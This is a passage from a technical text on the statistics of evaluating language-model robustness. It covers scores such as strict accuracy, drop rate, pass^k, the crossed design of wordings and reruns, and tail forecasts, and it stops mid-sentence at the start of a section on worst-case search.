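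When a question has several rewordings, the scorer has to choose which result to compare with the original. Faghih and colleagues use the majority vote, so a question counts as lost only if the original was right and most of the results were not. Their *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the original result differs from the majority result. Where they allowed three results (right, wrong or refusal), it also includes changes between a wrong answer and a refusal. The smallest model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen-3 0.6B, scored 0.0% on a set of hard factual questions both in the original wording and by majority vote, so its mismatch rate of 9.1% came entirely from changes between wrong answers and refusals.

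A stricter choice is to count the right answer as lost if the model fails on any rewording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors, then tested other models only on questions they had answered correctly in the original wording. On simple factual questions, GPT-5 failed on a single paraphrase 9.9% of the time and on at least one of five 26.0% of the time. It had answered 54.9% of the original questions correctly, so its strict accuracy, the share of questions it got right in the original wording and all five paraphrases, was about 41% (54.9% × (1 − 0.260)).

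Even that figure slightly overstates robustness. Yu and colleagues count a failure only if a judge model accepts the paraphrase as equivalent to the original, but they keep questions with rejected paraphrases in the denominator, as if the model had passed. On one dataset, the judge accepted 87% of the paraphrases. If the rejected ones were spread evenly, GPT-5's reported one-paraphrase error rate on that dataset would rise from 6.2% to about 7.1% when counting only accepted paraphrases.

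Conditional rates also compare models on different questions. On another of the datasets, GPT-5's rates are computed over the 9,912 questions it first answered correctly, and a small Qwen model's rates over 1,702. GPT-5's set probably includes harder questions, on which answers may be more likely to change. If a model gets its least stable questions wrong in the original wording, they are left out of the count and its loss rate improves. Strict accuracy avoids both problems because it is always computed over the full set of questions.

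### Conflicting answers

Unlike mismatch and flip rates, the share of instances with conflicting results gives the original wording no special role. It counts every instance on which the model's results differ between any two versions. Faghih and colleagues call this the non-determinism rate, which is confusing because they had switched off random sampling and varied only the wording.

If each answer is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, an instance has a conflict exactly when its best score is 1 and its worst is 0. The share of instances with conflicts is therefore best-case accuracy minus strict accuracy, which can be used to check published figures. For GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues report a best-case accuracy of 96.5%, but a strict accuracy of 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, so the share of conflicts should be either 26.5% or 9.3%. They report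 conflicts on 25.9% of the problems the model first got right and 36.2% of those it first got wrong, which works out to 26.5% of all problems and matches the lower strict accuracy. But they also report an overall share of 15.05%, which matches neither, so it is unclear from the published tables which strict accuracy is right.

The share of conflicts treats a single stray error like an even split. Three other measures use the proportions. Let p be the share of an instance's versions that received a particular result. The *mode share* is the largest p. *Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two versions drawn at random received different results:

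$$1-\sum_{\ell} p_\ell^2$$

The disagreement score is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 for nine right answers and one wrong, and 0.5 for five of each. The formula allows the same version to be drawn twice, so it understates disagreement in small sets. For example, two versions with different results score 0.5, even though the only pair of distinct versions disagrees. Multiplying by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of versions, corrects this.

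The third measure, *normalised entropy*, is

$$-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

This score reaches 1 only if every version gets a different result, which can't happen with more than two versions when the only results are right and wrong. An even split between right and wrong scores 0.50 with four versions and 0.30 with ten, so a question can look more stable because the tester wrote more rewordings. Mode share and pairwise disagreement are easier to compare across sets of different sizes.

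All of these measures depend on whether different wrong answers count as different results. For GPT-3.5 on competition mathematics, Faghih and colleagues found an average pairwise disagreement of 0.13 when they counted all wrong answers as the same result and 0.35 when they counted different wrong numbers as different results. The first method treats a model that gives a new wrong number each time as perfectly stable, though few people reading its answers would call it stable.

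### The order of operations

Researchers often test several prompt templates, which are fixed phrasings that surround every question, and report the accuracy of the worst one. This can be much higher than strict accuracy. For example, if there are three questions and each of three templates fails only on a different one, the worst template's accuracy is 2/3, but strict accuracy is 0 because the model answers no question correctly under all three templates.

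| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Question 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The worst template scores 67%, and strict accuracy is 0%. To find the first figure, the tester averages down each column and then takes the lowest average. To find the second, the tester takes the lowest cell in each row and then averages those. In general,

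$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j c_{ij}\;\le\;\min_j\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{ij}$$

The lowest cell in each row is no higher than that row's cell for any given template. Strict accuracy is the average of these lowest cells, so it is at most the accuracy of any template, including the worst. It equals the worst template's accuracy only if that template fails on every question that any template fails. Likewise, the highest cell in each row is at least as high as any template's cell, so the best template's accuracy is at most best-case accuracy.

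An engineer who will build one template into a product needs the accuracy on each template (each column), since users will never see the others. When users write their own prompts, they aren't limited to one template, and the accuracy on the worst template can make the model look far more dependable than it is. Free paraphrases don't form meaningful columns, because the third paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another. The tester can therefore only score each question across its own paraphrases (along the rows).

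HELM, the benchmark described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, applies a set of mild changes to each instance, such as altered capitalization and common misspellings. It takes the model's worst result across those changes, then averages these worst results over all instances. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this average is strict accuracy.

HELM also takes the minimum when scores are graded. On some question-answering tasks, it measures accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. If three versions of a question score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the instance counts as 0.5. The final robustness score is the average of these minimums, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model was reliable on 60% of the questions, as it might have lost some quality on nearly all of them.

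The benchmark leaves out long-form writing because it is hard to specify how the reference text should change when the prompt does. It also does not search for the worst possible change, which would take many queries per instance, each depending on the last. Its "worst" therefore means the worst of a short, fixed list of changes, and its score, like any other strict score, is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

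It is easy to miss whether a rule of this kind counts the original among the versions. If it doesn't, a question that the model gets wrong in its original wording but right after every change counts as a success, so the robustness score can exceed accuracy on the original questions.

### The performance drop rate

A model that falls from 90% to 80% and one that falls from 20% to 10% have both lost ten points, but the second has lost half of its correct answers. The *performance drop rate*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on prompts, expresses the loss as a fraction of the original score:

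$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{s_p}{s_o}$$

Here sₒ is the score on the original and sₚ is the average score on the changed versions. The two models have drop rates of 11% and 50%.

The drop rate works well enough for a whole benchmark. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) points out a problem with computing it for each instance and averaging the results. One of the paper's examples asks whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, wrongly answered yes to the original question but correctly answered no to two of five variants, one of which was the same question in capital letters. The average score over the variants is 0.4, but the original score is 0, so the formula divides by zero.

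Testers commonly leave out instances whose drop rate is undefined, which biases the average. When an original answer is scored as either right or wrong, every improvement starts from a score of zero, so this removes all the improvements and none of the losses. In the 1,000-question example, the 85 gained questions are left out. The 90 lost questions each have a drop rate of 1, and the other 825 have a drop rate of 0, following Ackerman and colleagues, who set it to 0 when both scores are zero. The average drop rate is therefore 90/915, or 9.8%. Applying the same formula to the accuracy on the whole benchmark, which fell from 80% to 79.5%, gives 0.6%, about a sixteenth as much.

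If the original can earn partial credit, the drop rate is lopsided in the other direction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. A model that did one of each would appear to have improved greatly, even though its average score had not changed.

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the drop rate with Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. They divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

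$$\tilde H=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{s_p}-\arcsin\sqrt{s_o}\right)$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and the reverse gives 0.5. The derivative question, whose score was undefined before, gives 0.44. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a given difference is easier to detect statistically. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 therefore has a magnitude of 0.295, about twice that of a fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

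They report both the average of these values and the average of their absolute values. With one rewording per question, each loss is −1 and each gain is 1, so the 1,000-question example has a signed average of −0.005 and an unsigned average of 0.175. These equal the change in accuracy and the flip share. With more rewordings, the averages only approximate those two measures, but comparing them still distinguishes a shift in one direction from movement in both directions. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, had a signed average of −0.04 and an unsigned average of 0.15 on factual questions about public figures, books and countries.

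The new measure fixes the undefined cases and the lopsidedness, and it comes with conventional thresholds for a small, medium or large effect. It is harder to explain to a non-statistician than a count of flipped questions, and it adds little to that count when answers are scored only as right or wrong. It also doesn't measure how accurate the answers were. On the same factual questions, Google's Flan-T5-XXL had an unsigned average of 0.06, which makes it look much more robust than Llama 3, but it answered only 13% of the original questions correctly, compared with 37% for Llama 3, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

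### Consistent answers can be wrong

ParaRel (Elazar et al., 2021) is a set of paraphrased factual queries that tests whether a language model makes the same prediction for each paraphrase of a fact. A model that completed every query with "Paris" would be perfectly consistent on such a test.

In *MM-R3*, a benchmark for models that take both images and text, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) call consistency necessary but not sufficient for robustness. In one task, they covered an object in each of 1,500 photographs in three ways and asked the model what was hidden. BLIP-2, a small model from 2023, named the right object 27.9% of the time, but 82.4% of its answers were consistent. An early version of Google's Gemini was right 55.3% of the time and consistent 45.2%. Ranking the two by consistency would put BLIP-2 far ahead, even though it was less accurate.

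When Chou and colleagues gave Gemini the same image and question repeatedly, its answers were consistent only 68.1% of the time, so some of its inconsistency did not come from changes to the input. BLIP-2, which ran without random sampling, scored 100% on that check.

Consistency is necessary for strict accuracy only when a question has exactly one right answer. In that case, a model that is right on every version gives the same answer every time, so strict accuracy can't exceed the share of questions with full agreement. If several answers are acceptable, a model can be right every time and still vary, as when it describes a hidden figure as a person in one reply and a baseball player in another.

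To reward both qualities, Chou and colleagues combine a correctness score and a consistency score in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. BLIP-2 gets 48.1 and Gemini 54.9. But a combined score can't show whether the consistent answers are the correct ones. Take two models that answer four questions in two versions each:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right twice | Right twice |
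| Question 2 | Right twice | Same wrong answer twice |
| Question 3 | Two different wrong answers | Right once |
| Question 4 | Two different wrong answers | Right once |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Questions with matching answers | 50% | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | 50% | 25% |

Any formula that uses only average accuracy and consistency gives these models the same score, although C is reliable on twice as many questions as D. Their strict accuracy differs because it counts only the questions that a model answers both correctly and consistently.

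Consistency is still useful when there is no answer key, as with questions from real users, because if a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be correct.

### Comparing free-form answers

So far, each cell in the grid has clearly been a 1 or a 0. A program can score multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but with free-form answers it has to decide whether "the second prize came in 1911" matches "1911". In the grid, an error in that decision looks the same as an error by the model.

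The simplest method is to check whether the reply contains the reference answer. Ackerman and colleagues do this for their factual questions, and Chou and colleagues do it to measure accuracy. If the reference is "1911", the check accepts a long sentence containing "1911", but it also accepts "not 1911 but 1903". It rejects "baseball player" when the reference is "person". For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues first convert answers to a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 match.

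Chou and colleagues compare answers using an encoder and count two as consistent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. This has the same weakness as using such scores to filter paraphrases. "She won it in 1911" and "She won it in 1903" differ in one number and would probably count as consistent, while a one-word answer and a full sentence with the same content might not. A similarity threshold also doesn't sort answers into groups. Answer A may be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C, so there may be no well-defined most common answer.

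People who took the hidden-object test gave consistent answers 95% of the time but matched the reference only 66% of the time. Their average similarity to the reference was 82%. Some of the answers that didn't match were presumably reasonable descriptions in different words, which may also partly explain BLIP-2's low accuracy.

The third method is to have other language models grade each answer against the reference. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four judges and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. They also gave the judges identical instructions for every version of a question, so that a change of grade would reflect the answer. The agreement rule may have led to missing data. They drew 511 questions about misconceptions, but their results cover between 226 and 419 of them, depending on the model. Disagreement among judges can't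 be the whole explanation, because the numbers also vary in mathematics, where no judges were needed. Whatever the cause, the models' scores are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

Grading errors distort strict accuracy, as bad paraphrases do, because one wrongly rejected answer fails the question. Testers should therefore reread a sample of graded answers, from both passed and failed questions, before publishing a strict score.

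### Which score to use

The right score depends on what somebody wants to know about the model.

| What somebody wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How often will a typical user get a correct answer? | Average accuracy over versions |
| On how many questions can users rely on the model however they phrase them? | Strict accuracy |
| Which fixed template should a product use? | Accuracy of each template |
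| How many of the benchmark's correct answers depend on its wording? | Loss rate |
| Did a rewrite change individual results as well as the total? | Flip share, with gains and losses separate |
| Could the model find the answer if somebody asked differently? | Best-case accuracy, for free-form answers only |
| How stable are the answers when nobody knows the right ones? | Pairwise disagreement between answers |

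No single row replaces the others. Average, strict and best-case accuracy together distinguish a model that cannot answer the questions from one that answers them correctly only in some wordings. Publishing the grid is better still, because readers can then compute any score they need and resolve discrepancies like those in the GPT-4.1 figures.

Strict and best-case accuracy should also be reported with the number of versions, because a model with 70% strict accuracy over three versions is very different from one with 70% over twenty.

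## How many versions to test, and how to separate wording from chance

Suppose a model answers the Curie question correctly in its original wording and incorrectly in a paraphrase. The paraphrase may have caused the error, or the model may sometimes get the original wrong too. To tell these apart, a tester has to give the model each wording more than once.

### Why the same input can produce different answers

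A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same reply.

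Models often give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies when sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

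The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Inside a model the discrepancies are usually tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two replies to the same question that diverged at such a point. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The replies therefore got different words at that point, and the model continued each from a different text.

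Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the many parallel threads of a graphics chip, whose scheduling can vary. Thinking Machines Lab objects that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time. It says the order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. A user can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also describes the thread explanation as incomplete. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit the batching explanation, since they changed the batch size and the hardware. When the Thinking Machines engineers switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. These routines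 were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching by running texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the likeliest token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, always where the top two tokens had very close scores. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one. When the researchers compared three number formats, they found 320 changes with the least precise, 45 with the next and none with the 32-bit format. Batching also had no effect at certain text lengths, so a tester who happened to use one of those would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

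These small changes can alter a benchmark score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across the combinations, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger set.

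Temperature zero can also exaggerate the importance of wording. Suppose a question has only two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the right one a 51% chance under one wording and a 49% chance under another. At temperature zero, the model is always right under the first wording and always wrong under the second. If the software samples from the probabilities instead, the rewording lowers the chance of a right answer by two percentage points. Faghih and colleagues switched sampling off, so the flips they counted include such near-ties as well as large effects of wording.

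### The same question ten times

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured how much ChatGPT's answers varied from run to run, using 719 hypotheses from business research articles. They asked whether each hypothesis was true or false and repeated the identical prompt ten times, first with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. An answer counted as correct if it matched the published study's finding.

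| Correct answers out of ten | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Four to nine | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| One to three | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| None | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |

SciTechDaily, a science news site, reported that ChatGPT gave consistent results for only about 73% of the hypotheses. In the original article, 72.9% is the share of hypotheses that got ten *correct* answers. Another 13.9% got ten wrong answers, which were also identical because the only possible answers were true and false. ChatGPT was therefore consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses, which is the article's own figure for 2025, compared with 80.2% for 2024.

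ChatGPT therefore contradicted itself on 13.2% of the hypotheses in 2025, about half as many as the press account implies. It was wrong all ten times on another 13.9%. In most of those cases it had probably accepted a false hypothesis as true, because it tended to answer "true" and was right only 16.4% of the time when the study had found no support for the hypothesis.

In 2024, accuracy also differed between the ten rounds by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.002), although the prompts were the same. This may still be chance, or something may have changed between rounds, such as the version of the model behind the website. The evidence for a difference was weaker in 2025 (p = 0.086).

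If Cicek and colleagues had used ten paraphrases instead of one repeated prompt, they might have attributed all of this variation to the wording.

### Crossing wordings with repetitions

In a *crossed design*, the tester writes several wordings of each question and runs every wording several times. For one question, let qⱼ be the chance that the model answers wording j correctly, W the number of wordings and p the average of the qⱼ. If the tester picks a wording at random and runs it once, the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) has variance p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

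$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}(q_j-p)^2}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}q_j(1-q_j)}_{\text{repetition}}$$

The wording part measures how much the success rate differs between wordings. The repetition part measures how uncertain the result remains once the wording is fixed. Three questions with the same average can divide very differently:

| Success rates | Average | Wording part | Repetition part |
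|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in half of the wordings, 0% in the rest | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% in half of the wordings, 10% in the rest | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% in every wording | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

A tester who ran ten wordings once each would see about five correct answers in all three cases, so couldn't tell the cases apart. Even with several runs, chance makes the observed success rates differ between wordings. With three runs each, the observed success rates in the last row would have a variance of about 0.08 (0.25 divided by 3), although wording has no effect there. The tester therefore estimates the repetition part from runs of the same wording, divides it by the number of runs per wording, and subtracts the result from the observed variance between wordings.

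Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same kind of split to separate differences between tasks from differences between runs of one task. Adding a level for wording gives the uncertainty of an average over N questions, each with W wordings run R times:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average accuracy})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\omega^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2}{WR}\right)$$

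Here τ² is the variance of success rates between questions, ω² the typical wording part and σ² the typical repetition part. The formula treats both questions and wordings as random draws from larger populations. Extra runs reduce only the last term, extra wordings reduce the last two, and extra questions reduce all three. A tester who is limited to ten answers per question therefore gets the most precise average from ten wordings run once each. But separating wording from chance requires at least two runs of the same wording, so five wordings run twice each may be the better compromise.

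In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury used a crossed design to test eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote an instruction in four wordings and ran each wording three times on each of 4,000 short news texts, which gave 48,000 replies per model. The instruction asked the model to assign the text to one of four topics and reply in JSON, a data format that programs can read. The reply had to contain the topic, a short supporting quotation and three phrases that indicated the topic.

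| Replies containing valid JSON | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

Qwen chose the same topic under each rewording as under the original wording for 94% to 95% of the texts. But a program that needed valid JSON would have failed on more than two-thirds of the replies to two of the rewordings.

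To check for chance, Maiti and Chowdhury compared the three runs of the original wording. Qwen's JSON result was the same in all three for 98.4% of the texts, and they concluded that its failures came from wording. With 4,000 texts, a drop of 67 points is certainly too large to be chance. But the check covers only the original wording, and a wording that succeeds 31% of the time leaves far more room for run-to-run variation than one that succeeds 98.6% of the time. Based on the published rates, the difference in average success between wordings accounts for 49% of the total variance in JSON validity for Qwen and 0.1% for Mistral. The rest is a mix of differences between texts, effects of wording on particular texts, and chance.

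The study's prompts also suggest a more specific cause for Qwen's failures. The original and rewording 2 say that the three phrases must form a "list". Rewordings 1 and 3, under which Qwen failed, leave that word out. In the example Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen gave the three phrases without the brackets that make a list in JSON. These two rewordings may therefore have dropped part of the instruction instead of rephrasing it. The missing word can't explain Llama 3's failures, which occurred under rewordings 1 and 2.

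Another of the study's measures doesn't match its definition. Maiti and Chowdhury define execution agreement as the share of texts for which both wordings produced a reply that obeyed every rule. For Qwen under the original and rewording 1, they report 16.4%, but only 0.7% of the replies to rewording 1 obeyed every rule, so agreement can't be higher than 0.7% under that definition. The reported figure probably includes pairs in which both replies contained valid JSON but broke a rule.

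### Why more versions lower strict accuracy

Strict accuracy depends on how many versions the tester tries. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model correctly answers a randomly drawn version of instance i in a single run. If the tester draws k versions independently, the chance that all k answers are right is pᵢ multiplied by itself k times. The expected strict accuracy is the average of this over the N instances:

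$$\mathbb{E}[\text{strict accuracy}]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

The table applies this formula to three models, each with an average accuracy of 90%.

| Versions per question | 90% success on every question | 100% on half of the questions, 80% on the rest | 100% on nine-tenths of the questions, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
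| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |

Each additional version exposes more errors if they are spread evenly across questions, but one version per question is enough to find them if they all fall on a few questions the model always gets wrong. Scores with different k are therefore not comparable. A model that scores 55% over ten versions could be more robust than one that scores 59% over five. The model in the middle column, for example, scores 55% over ten versions and would score 66% over five.

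If ChatGPT's chance of being right in 2025 had been 80% on every one of the 719 hypotheses, it would have been right all ten times on about 11% of them. It was actually right all ten times on 72.9%, because most of its errors fell on a minority of the hypotheses.

The formula does not distinguish errors caused by wording from errors caused by chance. A model with a 1% random error rate on every run would have an expected strict accuracy of 82% over 20 versions even if wording had no effect. The tester can measure the effect of chance separately by running one wording of each question k times and counting the questions the model answers correctly every time.

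Suppose a model always answers a question correctly in half of its wordings and never in the rest. The chance of ten correct answers is 50% if you run one randomly chosen wording ten times, but only 0.1% if you run ten randomly drawn wordings once each. If the model instead has a 50% success rate in every wording, both chances are 0.1%. In general, the repeated-wording score, averaged over the choice of wording, is at least as high as the score over different wordings, because the average of the qⱼᵏ is never less than pᵏ. The gap between the two scores is the loss due to wording.

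### Estimating the chance that every run succeeds

The best-known score for repeated runs comes from tests of agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had models act as customer-service agents and introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, their estimate of the chance for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

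The estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With eight successes in ten runs, there are 56 ways to choose five successful runs and 252 ways to choose any five, so the estimate for k = 5 is 22%.

A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 33% here, but its estimates are too high on average. If a task has a true success rate of 50%, the chance of two successes in a row is 25%. Two test runs produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% or 100% in these three cases, which averages 37.5%. Yao and colleagues' estimate gives 0%, 0% or 100%, which averages the correct 25%.

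However, their estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Higher estimates in other samples balance these zeros, so the formula is still unbiased, but the zeros hide the difference between a task the model never completes and one it sometimes does. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each, therefore uses the simpler formula and accepts its bias. Readers comparing pass^k between benchmarks need to check which formula each one uses.

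GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks in a single run (k = 1), but on only about 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs (k = 8). A 61% success rate on every task would have given 2% at k = 8, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. These figures reflect both wording and chance, because another language model plays the customer and can phrase the same request differently in each run.

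The same estimate works for versions of a question. A tester who has tried 20 randomly drawn versions can compute the expected strict accuracy for any k up to 20 by setting n to 20 and c to the number of versions the model answered correctly. Two studies that tested different numbers of versions can then be compared at the smaller number, if they used the same questions and drew their versions the same way.

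### What a clean record proves

If a model answers 20 versions of a question correctly, its failure rate on that question could still be well above zero. Let u be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent versions produce no failure is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Versions tested without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
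|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the limit is about 3/n. Most tests of paraphrasing use three to twenty versions per question, so a model that answers every version of a question correctly could still fail often on other versions of it.

The calculation assumes that the versions are drawn independently from the wordings that matter. Twenty paraphrases that one model writes in a single reply may be close copies of one another, and would then provide less information than 20 independent ones. Some perturbation sets are small enough to test in full. For example, four answer options have only 24 possible orders, and a tester who tries them all has only run-to-run variation left to account for.

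Another error is to test many questions, select those with no failures, and apply the 14% limit to each. If 1,000 questions all have a true failure rate of 20%, about 12 will still pass all 20 versions by chance, and the limit will be wrong for all 12.

Testing more versions also does not make up for having few questions. If the 719 hypotheses were a random sample, the 72.9% with ten correct answers would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. With 50 hypotheses, the margin would be about 12 points, however many times the tester repeated each prompt.

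The result also applies only to the system tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt or tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### Between the average and the worst case

Two proposals from research on image classifiers offer a range of measures between average accuracy and worst-case accuracy.

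Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the Worst and Average Case*, raise the loss (a numerical measure of error) on each perturbed input to a power q, average over random perturbations, and take the q-th root. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an instance with failure rate f scores

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}^q]\right)^{1/q}=f^{1/q}$$

At q = 1 the measure is the ordinary average, so a failure rate of 1% scores 0.01. The same failure rate scores 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10. As q grows, the score for any nonzero failure rate approaches 1, which is the score for constant failure. Random draws seldom find the rare errors that dominate the score at high q, so Rice and colleagues used a sampling method that favours perturbations with a high loss.

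Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead set a tolerance ρ and require the model to be right on all but that share of perturbations. For the instances in a benchmark, the corresponding score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i\ge 1-\rho]$$

With ρ = 5%, a question passes if the model correctly answers at least 95% of its versions. This measure is easier to explain than a q-th root. Unlike strict accuracy, its true value doesn't depend on how many versions the tester tries, and extra versions only make the estimate more precise.

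A good estimate can still take many versions. If a model answers 59 versions of a question without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that question is about 5%. But if the true failure rate is 3%, low enough to pass, the model still has an 83% chance of failing at least once in 59 tries. The tester would need several hundred versions to confirm that the rate is below 5%.

Both measures also need a probability for each version. For images, researchers can set these probabilities by adding random noise of a fixed size to the pixels. For text, the result depends on how the tester obtains the paraphrases.

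### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of a thousand prompts is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method uses each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, which is higher for some prompts than others even if no failure occurs in the test. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the tester can compute p from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear.

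They convert each probability to a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Next they take the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score itself. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the far end of this plot is close to a straight line. Extending the line shows how high the worst score is likely to be in a much larger set of prompts.

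Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a failure probability of one in a million, which is a score of −2.63, and that on the fitted line the share of prompts falls tenfold for every 0.5 added to the score. The worst of a million prompts, a thousand times as many, should then score about 1.5 higher, at −1.13. That score converts to a failure probability of 4.6%, or about one in 22, even though the model would almost certainly not have failed at all in the test of 1,000 prompts.

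A small change in the slope of the line changes the forecast substantially. If the score rose by 0.4 per tenfold drop instead of 0.5, the predicted probability would be 1.6%, and if it rose by 0.6, the prediction would be 10%. Errors of this size are plausible because a tester fits the slope to only a handful of extreme prompts.

Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict the emergence of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That is good evidence for extrapolating from a thousand prompts to a million, but not to a trillion. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. The sample would not reveal a separate group of very rare prompts that fail for a different reason, such as a particular string of characters.

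Their prompts differ in content, so the forecast describes a stream of requests rather than versions of one question. A tester could apply the same steps to many paraphrases of a single question, with p as the chance of a wrong answer. Either forecast holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it does not apply when someone deliberately searches for a wording that fails.

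## Searching for the worst version and proving that none fails

A single wrong answer to a valid version of a question proves that the model isn't robust on that question. A search that finds no wrong answer doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better search might still find one. It also doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, since that would require testing randomly drawn versions.

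A search therefore gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that covers the whole perturbation set:

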